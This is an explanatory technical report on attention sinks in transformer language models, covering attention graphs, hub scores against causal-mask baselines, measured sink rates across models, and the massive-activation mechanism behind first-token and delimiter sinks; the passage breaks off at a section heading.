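# Attention sinks as hub tokens in transformer attention graphs

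## Attention weights as a graph of tokens

An attention sink is a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention from the other tokens in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It is usually an unremarkable token, such as the marker at the start of a text, a line break or a full stop. In many models, a large share of the attention heads (the units that pass information between tokens) put most of their weight on the sink. In a graph of those weights, the sink is in the middle, with links from nearly all the other tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of attention sinks.

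Researchers disagree about what such a hub does. Some think it absorbs attention that a head has no use for, while others think it sends a shared signal to many tokens at once. The answer matters for comparing these tokens with the hubs of brain networks, or with the global workspace, which in one theory of consciousness broadcasts selected information to many specialised processes in the brain. Both interpretations start from the attention weights, so it helps to know how a transformer computes them.

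### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, and special markers such as BOS, the beginning-of-sequence marker that many models place first. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used vectors of 512 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96), and each layer adds its output to every token's vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Each layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

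Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between tokens; the rest processes each token separately. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel (eight in the 2017 model), each with its own learned matrices. A head multiplies the residual stream $x_i$ of token $i$ by three of these matrices to produce three shorter vectors, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The queries and keys determine which tokens a token receives information from, and the values contain that information.

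To find how much token $i$ reads from token $j$, the head takes the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. It divides the result by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in each vector (64 in the original model, so it divides by 8). Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products of long vectors tend to run large, and they suspected that very large scores would leave the next step with almost no gradient to learn from. That next step is softmax, a function that turns the scores into attention weights:

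$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k} \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The exponentials turn modest differences in score into large differences in weight. If a token can attend to two tokens and one scores 2.2 higher than the other, their weights are about 0.9 and 0.1. The division makes the weights from each token in a head sum to exactly 1. A token can therefore spread its attention across many tokens or concentrate it on one, but it cannot reduce the total. Every weight is also greater than zero as long as the scores are finite.

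Models that generate text use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Without the mask, the model could copy the next token during training instead of learning to predict it. The mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before softmax, which makes its weight zero. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head of every layer, whatever the text.

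With the weights in hand, the head computes its output for token $i$. Elhage and colleagues set this out in three steps: compute a value vector for every token, add up the value vectors in proportion to the attention weights, and multiply the sum by an output matrix that brings it back to the size of the residual stream. In one line:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad v_j = W_V\, x_j$$

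The model adds $h_i$ to the residual stream of token $i$. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors before each layer.) Elhage and colleagues conclude from the formula that the weights $A_{ij}$ determine which tokens the head moves information from, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ separately determine what it moves. This distinction matters for sinks because a picture of attention weights shows only which tokens the head moves information from.

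### The attention graph and its two directions

The table below is for a made-up attention head processing a four-token text: BOS, "The", "cat", "sat". Each row represents the token that is attending, and each column represents a token it can attend to.

| Reader | BOS | The | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| sat | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

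Every row of the table sums to 1, and the causal mask sets the weights above the diagonal to zero. The table defines a graph, called the attention graph, with a node for each token and an edge for each non-zero weight. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, calls it a "soft topology". An ordinary graph neural network is given its links in advance, whereas a transformer computes its own links and their strengths for each input.

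Building such a graph from a real model requires choosing how to combine the heads and which edges to keep. *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026), a method for detecting false statements by language models, averages the weights over all heads in a layer and then keeps only the strongest edges, which gives one graph per layer. Without a cut-off, the graph would include every permitted edge, because softmax gives each one a positive weight. Averaging is also convenient, but it combines a head that puts a weight of 0.9 on the first token with a head that attends only to neighbouring tokens, so the graph no longer shows that some heads use the sink and others do not.

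Papers differ on which way the edges point. "Sat" gives BOS a weight of 0.7, and Samaga and colleagues treat this as the weight of an edge from "sat" to BOS. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, use the opposite direction, so an edge from $j$ to $i$ means that $i$ attends to $j$. *Compactor* (2025), a method for saving memory in language models, likewise takes $A_{ij}$ to measure how strongly the model routes information from position $j$ to position $i$. Both conventions are valid because attention points from the reader to the token it reads, while information moves from that token to the reader.

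The two edge directions are easy to confuse. Gladia Research Group's blog post *Attention sinks from the graph perspective* describes softmax as normalising each node's outgoing weights, then a few paragraphs later treats the same weights as an average over incoming links. This doesn't affect much of the algebra, but it matters when asking whether a hub collects something or distributes it.

The word "sink" depends on the first convention. In MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, the 2023 StreamingLLM paper's first author recounts plotting the attention of Llama-2, an open model from Meta. In most layers, large amounts of attention went to the very first tokens, regardless of what was being predicted at the current token. This reminded him of graph theory from his undergraduate days. In a directed graph, a sink is a vertex with no outgoing connections, so whatever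 flows in stays there. The first tokens seemed to soak up attention in the same way, so he called them attention sinks.

The analogy works when the arrows represent attention. If they are reversed to follow the information, the same token becomes a source, so the first token of a language model is not a place where information collects, even though it is called a "sink". In the example, the causal mask prevents BOS from taking in information from "The", "cat" or "sat", while all three take in information from BOS. Wu and colleagues call a node a "center node" if paths lead from it to every other node in the graph, and the first token is one under the causal mask.

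The second mismatch with the textbook concerns outgoing edges, which a sink in graph theory does not have. Ignoring its self-loop, BOS meets this definition, but the mask guarantees that whatever the attention weights are. A full stop halfway through a text fails the definition however much attention it receives, because it attends to earlier tokens. People now use "attention sink" to mean a token that receives a lot of attention weight, so identifying one requires a way to measure that weight.

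### How much attention a token receives

We can measure how much attention a token receives by adding up its column. We exclude BOS's own row because the mask fixes its weight on itself at 1. In the remaining three rows, BOS receives $0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4$, "The" 0.30, "cat" 0.25 and "sat" 0.05. Each row sums to 1, so BOS receives 2.4 of the 3 units of attention in these rows.

A sum of this kind grows with the length of the text, so it is more useful to divide by the number of tokens that could have attended. The result is the received attention of a token, the simplest hub score. For BOS it is $2.4 / 3 = 0.8$: on average, a reader in this head spends four fifths of its attention there. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, use nearly the same score. For the $k$-th of $T$ tokens they compute

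$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1} \sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{ik}$$

which keeps the token's own row in the average. That would put BOS at $3.4/4 = 0.85$. In a text of several hundred tokens the one forced entry hardly matters, but in a toy example it is visible.

The division also changes which token is the bigger hub. "The" has a larger column sum than "cat" (0.30 versus 0.25) but lower received attention (0.10 versus 0.125), because three tokens could attend to "The" and only two could attend to "cat".

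Su and colleagues also use column sums, counting a token as a sink if its sum exceeds the average column sum by some large factor. They cite a factor of 1,000 from earlier work. Every row sums to 1, so the average column sum over all rows is exactly 1, and no column sum can exceed the number of tokens in the text. A factor of 1,000 therefore rules out sinks in any text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. Su and colleagues also require a sink to carry little information relative to the attention it attracts, which builds a view of what the token does into the definition. While the function of these tokens is still disputed, it seems better to let "attention sink" mean only a token that gets a disproportionate share of attention from many others, whatever the token does.

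### What the causal mask does by itself

Disproportionate compared with what? Suppose a head has no preferences at all, and each token spreads its attention evenly over everything it may read. "The" gives 1/2 each to BOS and itself, "cat" gives 1/3 to each of three tokens, and "sat" gives 1/4 to each of four. With BOS's own row left out as before, the columns come to this:

| | BOS | The | cat | sat |
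|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column sum, example head | 2.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Column sum, uniform attention | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Received attention, example head | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Received attention, uniform attention | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

A head that spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens still gives more than two thirds of the attention in those three rows to the first two tokens. Column sums alone would therefore suggest a hub at the start of the text even in a model that has learned nothing, so hub scores should be compared with this even-attention baseline. BOS receives about 2.2 times its baseline. The other three tokens all receive less than theirs, and "The" falls far short, although its column sum looked like the second largest in the head.

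Engineers encountered this bias when compressing the KV cache, where a language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens as it generates text. One family of methods saves space by discarding the tokens with the smallest accumulated attention, meaning the smallest column sums. *AhaKV* (2025) proves that the expected column sum falls steadily from left to right if all the weights in a row have the same expected value, which is a statistical version of the uniform case. In an example in *ZipCache* (2024), accumulated attention ranks the tokens of the user's final question as unimportant because they come at the end, where few tokens can attend to them. A compression method that relied on this ranking would discard the question the model has to answer.

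Some remedies remove more of the early tokens' advantage than others. *KVpop* (2026) has an option that divides a token's score by the number of later queries that can attend to it, much as received attention does. This corrects for early tokens being visible to more queries, but the first of those queries also have few other tokens to attend to. With uniform weights, for example, "The" gives half its attention to each of the two tokens available to it. This second advantage is why received attention under uniform weights still falls from 0.36 to 0.25 in the table. *AhaKV* instead sums only the most recent rows, which removes most of the second advantage too, because late queries can attend to nearly all tokens.

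*Compactor* scores tokens without the causal mask, comparing every token's query with every token's key, including those of later tokens. In heads from Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting attention maps still show vertical stripes in the half that the mask would normally hide, and some of the stable structure lines up with separator tokens. This is modest evidence that some columns stand out for reasons other than how many tokens the mask allows to attend to them, though the model learned its queries and keys with the mask in place. The problem does not arise in models without a causal mask, such as BERT, because uniform attention gives every column the same sum.

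Hub scores also depend on the length of the text. Gu and colleagues say that a head has a sink at the first token when $\alpha_1$ exceeds 0.3, though they admit that there is no principled way to choose this threshold. They compare models on texts of 64 tokens, where uniform attention would give the first token a score of about 0.07, so a head that exceeds 0.3 favors that token. In the four-token example, uniform attention would score 0.52 on their formula and pass the threshold without favoring the first token. Hub scores from texts of different lengths therefore can't be compared directly.

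### Where a head reads and what it gets

Even when a token clears its baseline by a wide margin on a text of decent length, people can draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of column. *TDGNet* (2026), another detector of false statements, is designed for models that write by refining a whole passage over many steps. It includes for comparison a simple score that counts how many tokens attend to each token in the final layer. The score is based on the "Hub Hypothesis", which holds that well-grounded, meaningful tokens act as attention sinks for what follows, while later steps ignore hallucinated ones. For Su and colleagues, a token that meaningful could hardly be a sink.

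The column cannot settle it. Before the output matrix, what the head collects for "sat" is

$$0.7\, v_{\text{BOS}} + 0.05\, v_{\text{The}} + 0.2\, v_{\text{cat}} + 0.05\, v_{\text{sat}}$$

and 0.7 is only a multiplier. If the value vector of BOS is close to zero, seven tenths of the reading contribute next to nothing; if it is long, BOS can drown out the rest. The attention graph is identical in the two cases. A column of high weights shows where heads read, and leaves open what they obtain there.

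## Which tokens become hubs, and how strongly

Researchers saw attention heads concentrating on a few tokens four years before anyone called those tokens attention sinks. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) presented a tool that draws the attention of every head in a model side by side. For OpenAI's GPT-2, many of the drawings showed all the attention going to the first token. The paper describes this as a null pattern, which appears when the linguistic property that a head tracks is missing from the text. It also suggests giving models a dedicated null position to receive this attention, so that people could distinguish it from meaningful attention to the first word.

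In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) ran GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token. Some heads gave it more than 97%, while heads in the initial layers gave it little. The sentences averaged 27.7 tokens, and a head that spread its attention evenly over the available tokens would give the first one about 14%, roughly a quarter of the measured average. They called attention to the first token "null attention" and removed it before studying how the heads track grammar, because they considered it uninformative.

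In the same month, *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reported something similar in BERT, a Google model with no causal mask. BERT's input starts with a [CLS] token, and a [SEP] token follows each of the two passages. Clark and colleagues gave it 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention went to the two [SEP] tokens. If attention were spread evenly, they would get about 1/64 of it between them, so they received more than 30 times their baseline. A second version of BERT that ignores capital letters showed a similar pattern, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

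The [SEP] tokens directed more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. This makes them close to sinks in the graph-theory sense, with hardly any outgoing edges to the rest of the text, even though no mask stops them from attending to it. Clark and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that [SEP] collects information about the passage for other tokens to use.

Xiao and colleagues, who gave attention sinks their current name in 2023, studied Llama-2-7B, a much larger model than GPT-2 small or BERT. They averaged its attention scores over 256 sentences of 16 tokens each. In the bottom two layers, tokens attended mostly to their recent neighbours. In every higher layer, the first token dominated across the heads. Sentences this short favour the first token, since uniform attention would already give it about 21%, but later measurements on longer texts found the same pattern.

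### The sink rate

A model with thousands of heads needs a summary number, and the usual one comes from Gu and colleagues. They take the hub score $\alpha_k$ of token $k$ in each head and count the heads in which it exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\text{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\!\left(\alpha_k^{l,h} > \epsilon\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The result is the sink rate, the share of heads in which token $k$ clears the threshold.

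The sink rate is the percentage of heads in which the first token's score exceeds a threshold, so it differs from the token's average share of attention. If a model has four heads and the first token's scores are 0.95, 0.85, 0.50 and 0.10, the token gets 60% of the attention on average. Its sink rate is 75% at a threshold of 0.3 and 50% at a threshold of 0.8. If the score of 0.95 fell to 0.81, the average would drop but neither sink rate would change.

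Gu and colleagues averaged over 100 sequences and found that the first token's sink rate tends to fall as texts get longer, and falls more steeply when the threshold is high. They chose a threshold of 0.3 because it was fairly strict and fairly stable across lengths. The first token's forced weight of 1 on itself explains very little of the decline, because a score of 0.3 requires an average weight of 0.289 from the other 63 tokens in a 64-token text and 0.3 in a very long text. The decline more likely occurs because longer texts contain more tokens worth attending to.

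Gu and colleagues measured the first token's sink rate in several open models on three kinds of input, with a threshold of 0.3 and a length of 64 tokens.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Most heads still favour the first token when the text is gibberish. When the text is a single token repeated, the hub disappears in three of the four models. Those three add no position information to a token's starting vector, so every copy ends up with the same residual stream and the first doesn't stand out. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, and its hub remains.

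### What the 80% figure measures

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, applied the same metric to Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, has 126 layers and 16,128 heads. They write in their introduction that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the BOS token, and in their list of contributions that 80% of the attention heads form strong sinks.

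These claims are different, and the measurement supports the one about heads. The sink rate is 78.29% over 170 prompts with a threshold of 0.8, which means BOS receives more than 80% of the attention in about 12,600 of the model's 16,128 heads.

The sink rate only places BOS's overall share of attention between about 63% and 96%, so a share of 80% is possible but not established. The share would be about 63% if BOS got barely more than 0.8 of the attention in each head counted as a sink and none in the rest. It would be about 96% if BOS got all of the attention in those heads and just under 0.8 in the others.

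The threshold also makes this result hard to compare with earlier ones. Barbero and colleagues report 46% for Llama 3.1 8B, while Gu and colleagues report 99% for Llama-3-8B, a closely related model of the same size. The prompts differ too, but the threshold probably accounts for most of the gap. If so, BOS receives between 0.3 and 0.8 of the attention in roughly half the heads of an 8-billion-parameter model. BOS is a hub in these heads by any ordinary standard, but much of their attention still goes to other tokens.

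Other measures don't use thresholds. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that in GPT2-Medium the first token receives 52% of all attention and is the most attended token in 76% of cases, counting each attending token in each head as one case. Su and colleagues cite a figure of 98% for Llama and other widely used models, which is the share of heads in which the first token is the most attended. Neither the 76% nor the 98% is a share of attention, and a token can rank first with only a small share if the head spreads its attention over a thousand tokens.

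*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) uses "sink mass", the attention the first token receives, averaged over all heads and layers. The average leaves out the first token's own row, as in the four-token example. For comparison, the paper cites Qiu and colleagues, who measured a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer.

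The baseline that Rizwan and colleagues use is too low. They say a model that spreads its attention evenly would score close to $1/T$ on a text of $T$ tokens, so a sink mass of 0.5 on 160 tokens would be about 80 times the even share. This ignores the causal mask, which raises the first token's even share to about 2.9% on a text of that length. A sink mass of 0.5 is therefore about 17 times the even share, which still makes the token a very large hub.

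### Differences between layers, heads and models

The early layers of language models tend to have weak sinks. Vig and Belinkov found this in GPT-2 small, Xiao and colleagues in Llama-2-7B, and Gu and colleagues across the Llama, Mistral, GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. Researchers agree less about later layers. Su and colleagues describe sinks as growing stronger through the intermediate and deep layers, but Barbero and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers of the Llama 3.1 models gave much less of their attention to BOS. Both could be right about different models, since Gu and colleagues found that sink heads are distributed differently across layers in different models.

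Heads within one model differ just as much. Vig and Belinkov's average of 57% includes heads that put more than 97% of their attention on the first token and early heads that largely ignore it, so the average may not match any particular head.

Further training for conversation has little effect on attention sinks. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, the chat versions of three Llama models had sink rates within one percentage point of the base versions, while Mistral-7B's rate fell from 97% to 88%. Even a model with 14 million parameters has sinks, although larger models in the same family often have stronger ones.

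Sinks also occur in models with few attention layers. AI21's Jamba has 32 layers, of which four are attention layers and the rest are Mamba layers, which carry information along the text in a running state. Gu and colleagues measured first-token sink rates of about 88% in two versions of Jamba. Most heads had an obvious sink, except for several in the third of the four attention layers. Su and colleagues report that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks (experts), broadly follow the pattern of ordinary language models. In these models, the sink tokens consistently go to the same very small set of experts.

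Studies seem to differ on how much the kind of text affects attention sinks. In *The Singular Anchor*, Khalil compared GPT-2, Llama and Mistral on five categories of text. The first token was the dominant sink in all three families, most strongly in Mistral. It received the most attention on short texts and the least on code. Gu and colleagues tested 17 kinds of text, including code from GitHub, and found that the kind of text had almost no effect on the sink rate.

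These results are compatible. If a head gives the first token 0.9 of its attention on prose and 0.5 on code, the attention that token receives nearly halves, but the head counts as a sink head at a threshold of 0.3 both times. Gu and colleagues saw small differences between kinds of text when they raised the threshold to 0.4. In short texts, the causal mask alone would produce some of the effect that Khalil found.

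### When the hub is another token

Xiao and colleagues argued that models typically use several initial tokens as sinks, rather than only the first, but their evidence for this comes mostly from Llama-2. They kept different numbers of initial tokens in the cache during long generation, along with the most recent ones, and measured perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better). Going from one initial token to four lowered perplexity from 11.88 to 9.59 for Llama-2-7B, left it unchanged for Falcon-7B (12.12) and MPT-7B (14.99), and slightly raised it for Pythia-12B.

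In Khalil's comparison, the first token received far more attention than the other initial tokens, by more than six standard deviations, which suggests a single hub. Measuring attention shows where it goes more directly than measuring perplexity, which could improve for other reasons when the model keeps more of the text. A second or third token could still matter to a model while receiving much less attention than the first.

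Training can also move the hub. Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models on text in which one fixed token always appeared at a chosen position. When it was always second, the second token had a sink rate of 69% and the first had a rate of zero. When it was always third, the third token became the hub, with a rate of 70%. In another experiment, they trained a model to start predicting only after a five-token prefix. A single sink formed, but it could be on any of the prefix tokens. Hubs are therefore commonly, but not necessarily, at the very start of the text.

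In ordinary language models, the first token attracts heavy attention, and so do some tokens in the middle of the text. Among these later tokens, Su and colleagues list full stops, line breaks and words with little meaning of their own. Gu and colleagues note that the later sinks are harder to study than the first token because they differ between models and have no fixed position. Partly for this reason, most available measurements are of the first token. Barbero and colleagues study only the first token because they regard it as by far the most common sink.

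Clark and colleagues found that BERT's deep heads shift their attention from [SEP] to full stops and commas, and that often more than half of a head's attention goes to these tokens. Those figures add up all the tokens of a type, so they don't show how much attention each token receives. Half of a head's attention gives each token 25% if two [SEP] tokens split it evenly, but only 5% if ten commas and full stops do. That 5% is still well above the 0.8% each token would get if attention were spread evenly over a 128-token segment, but the graph would show ten modest hubs spread through the text.

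A full stop also differs from BOS because it can attend to the sentence before it. BOS has the same residual stream at the start of every text, but two full stops in the same paragraph can have quite different vectors.

### Images and other models without a causal mask

BERT's attention to [SEP] is good evidence that hubs can form without a causal mask. Hubs also form in vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches, treat each patch as a token, and let all patches attend to each other. Su and colleagues report that the sinks are usually patches of plain background, often near the edge of the image. Their positions vary between images because no patch position is uninteresting in every image.

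Models that take both images and text can have two kinds of hub. They inherit the BOS sink from their underlying language model, and they also have visual sinks, which are image patches that attract attention whether or not they are relevant to the question. Su and colleagues report that visual sinks are common in the shallow layers of the image encoder and in the early stages of combining image and text, and become sparser in deeper layers. The BOS sink follows roughly the opposite pattern, as it is weak in the early layers of a language model. A hub score averaged over the whole network would therefore mix the two kinds of sink.

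Diffusion transformers, which Su and colleagues also cover, generate an output by removing noise over many steps. They recompute attention weights at every step, so each output has a series of attention graphs, and a token could be a hub in only some of them. Measuring a sink here means following its score across steps as well as layers.

### Whether a sink must be uninformative

All the measurements above identify hubs by attention alone, whereas Su and colleagues also require a sink to contribute little for the attention it gets. They observe that sinks in very different architectures are consistently uninformative tokens, such as BOS, [SEP] and background patches. Some of this consistency comes from their definition, which excludes hubs that contribute a lot.

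"Uninformative" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a token carries little meaning as text, as a full stop does, or that it adds little to a head's output, which depends on its value vector. Someone who applied the survey's definition strictly would have to check how much BOS adds to the output of each of the 12,600 heads in Llama 3.1 405B before calling it a sink in any of them.

One argument for the stricter definition is that a definition based on attention alone could include a token that gets attention because it is relevant, such as the name of the person a passage is about. Comparing tokens with their baselines doesn't rule this out. But if a name became a hub in most heads, that would be an interesting fact about the model, and it would be odd to exclude the name before checking what it contributes.

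Xiao and colleagues, Gu and colleagues and Barbero and colleagues all identify sinks by attention. They think these tokens have little meaning, but they don't use that to identify them. Older names also imply something about the attention's effect. "Null attention" suggests that nothing happens when a head reads the first token, and Clark and colleagues explicitly suggest that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op". Both ideas may be correct, but they need evidence, so from here on this report defines "attention sink" by attention alone.

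## Why the first token and delimiters attract attention

Under the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so a head has nothing to average there. It simply multiplies the token's vector by its value and output matrices. Adding up the heads in a layer gives

$$\Big(\sum_{h} W_O^{h}\, W_V^{h}\Big)\, x_1$$

The matrix in brackets contains only trained weights, so an attention layer applies the same linear map to the first token in every text. For later tokens, the layer mixes information from the token itself and the tokens before it, in proportions that change with the text. The feed-forward block, the other half of a layer, processes each token separately, so the first token's vector depends only on which token it is, at any depth in the model.

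*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how this token becomes a sink in Llama and Qwen models.

### An early block amplifies one direction

In Llama-2-7B, the first token's vector is about as large as other tokens' vectors until it reaches the feed-forward block of the second layer. That block adds values several orders of magnitude larger than usual to a few of the vector's 4,096 coordinates. These extreme values are called massive activations.

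The block can do this because it multiplies two linear functions of its input, which makes its output quadratic. For the few affected coordinates, Sun and colleagues found that a single direction $s$ accounts for nearly all of the output:

$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde{x})^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the block's normalised input, $d$ is its number of coordinates, $\theta$ is the angle between $\tilde{x}$ and $s$, and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant for coordinate $k$. With 4,096 coordinates, a token aligned exactly with $s$ produces $4{,}096\,\lambda_k$, while a token in a random direction produces about $\lambda_k$ on average. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they become large together, in nearly fixed ratios.

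Later blocks typically add values to these coordinates that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activation, so it persists through most of the network. The feed-forward block of layer 31, the second-to-last layer, cancels it by adding values of similar size with the opposite sign.

### Different tokens become nearly the same vector

Before each attention layer, Llama models apply RMSNorm, which rescales every token's vector to the same length. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1000, 500, 3, −2) and (1200, 600, −4, 1), which differ in the last two coordinates, where an ordinary token would carry its information. RMSNorm turns them into roughly (1.79, 0.89, 0.01, 0.00) and (1.79, 0.89, −0.01, 0.00). The massive activations in the first two coordinates determine each vector's length, so dividing by it shrinks the other coordinates to almost zero.

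Sun and colleagues found that, in Llama-2-7B, the vectors of the affected tokens pointed in various directions before the amplifying block, but their cosine similarity approached 1 after it. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) likewise reports that the normalised vectors of sink tokens in the same model vary extremely little until layer 31, where the massive activation disappears. An attention layer can therefore receive almost identical inputs for two full stops from different sentences if both have massive activations, even though each has attended to different words.

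A head computes a token's key from this normalised vector. Since only a few coordinates are far from zero, only a few rows of the key matrix affect the key, and it is almost the same in every text. Sun and colleagues found that the sink keys typically occupied one or two of the 128 dimensions in a Llama-2-7B head. The value vector comes from the same input, so it is also nearly constant, and it is usually short.

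A constant key attracts attention only if the queries of other tokens match it better than they match ordinary keys. According to Sun and colleagues, this happens in only some heads, which is why a token can be a hub in one head and unremarkable in another. They illustrate it with a two-dimensional map of the queries and keys in one head of each kind. Such maps can distort distances, so this is the weakest part of their account.

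Better evidence comes from Gu and colleagues, who split the dot product into lengths and angles:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert\,\cos(q_i, k_j)$$

In Llama-3-8B, the first token's key has a much smaller norm than other keys, which by itself would lower its attention score. It still scores higher because its angle to the queries is smaller. For example, a key half as long as the others scores three times as high if its cosine with the query is 0.6 and theirs is 0.1.

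*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which ordinary keys and queries cluster on opposite sides of the origin. Their dot products are mostly negative, so a sink key near the origin gets the highest score with a value close to zero. The two descriptions differ on the angle, but either arrangement would produce a sink because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

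### What sets off the amplifier

Sun and colleagues put each token in a model's vocabulary in first position to find out which ones trigger massive activations. In the seven models they tested, between 98.4% and 99.9% of tokens did so in that position, but they rarely did so later in a text. In Llama-2-7B, only 113 of 32,000 tokens did not trigger them in first position. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose vectors had barely changed during training.

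They attribute this to the fixed linear map, which steers first tokens towards $s$. But a fixed map alone wouldn't send tens of thousands of different tokens in one direction, so the trained weights must also contribute.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, suggest that the weights respond to the first token's attention output because it is not an average. It is a single value vector and can be far from typical, while later tokens' outputs average many value vectors and so end up close to the typical one. In an early layer of Llama-2-7B, they found that the first token's attention output varied much more across random texts than the output at later positions. A neuron in the same layer's feed-forward block responded strongly to the first token and hardly at all to the others. This neuron has unusually large weights and writes to only a few coordinates,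 much like the amplifier described above.

Sink tokens vary a lot before the amplifier and very little after it. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) finds the initial difference even in untrained models with random weights. In these models, the variance of a token's vector is inversely proportional to its position, just as the average of ten independent values has a tenth of the variance of one. The paper hypothesises that training makes the first token a sink because it already stands out.

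Li and colleagues tested their explanation by preventing the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it, and the token became a new sink. It also became a sink when they pushed its attention output further from the average value vector, but not when they multiplied the whole output by the same factor. The output's distance from the average therefore matters more than its size.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on five models in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. They removed the BOS token and forced the 16th token to attend only to itself. The table gives sink rates at a threshold of 0.3. Its second column comes from a separate test of position encoding, which the next subsection explains.

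| Model | First token | First token, key position changed | 16th token | 16th token, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.1% | 92.7% | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.2% | 91.3% | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.7% | 79.3% | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 73.4% | 75.5% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.4% | 15.3% | 3.7% | 15.1% |

In four of the five models, isolating an ordinary token in the middle of a text made it a sink in about half of the heads or more. Isolating it in only the first three layers produced 90–93% of the effect, while isolating it in only middle or late layers produced almost none. This fits an amplifier near the start of the network.

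Mistral-7B is the exception because its sink seems to depend mainly on the BOS token itself. The first token's sink rate is 98% with BOS in its usual place and 3% without BOS. When Kiya and colleagues moved BOS to the 16th position, its sink rate there was 64%. The Llama models, by contrast, had strong sinks at both the moved BOS and the new first token.

Kiya and colleagues propose that when a token attends only to itself, this matters because it keeps value vectors from mixing. They tested this with texts that repeat one token. Each token's attention spreads over the earlier copies, but nothing mixes because all the copies have the same value vector. In Llama-3.2-3B, every copy developed massive activations, but the sink rate was zero, as in Gu and colleagues' repeated-token texts, because no copy stood out. When Kiya and colleagues put a different token in the second position, mixing began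 there, and the first token's sink rate rose to about 80% in both Llama models and 54% in Qwen2-7B. It reached only 16% in Mistral-7B and stayed at zero in Pythia-1B, so the hypothesis has good support in three of the five models.

Delimiters can attend to earlier tokens, but Sun and colleagues argue that they are still isolated because they attend mostly to themselves. RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and the vectors of full stops and newlines happen to line up with these factors. This makes the vectors unusually large after normalisation, and several early heads then put most of a delimiter's attention on the delimiter itself, whatever came before it. Its attention output is therefore close to its own value vector, as it would be in first position, and the amplifier treats it in the same way. The experiments on the 10th and 16th tokens make this plausible, since they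 show that isolating a token in mid-text can create a sink. But the isolation in those experiments was artificial, and Kiya and colleagues leave open whether natural mid-text sinks form this way.

### What position encoding contributes

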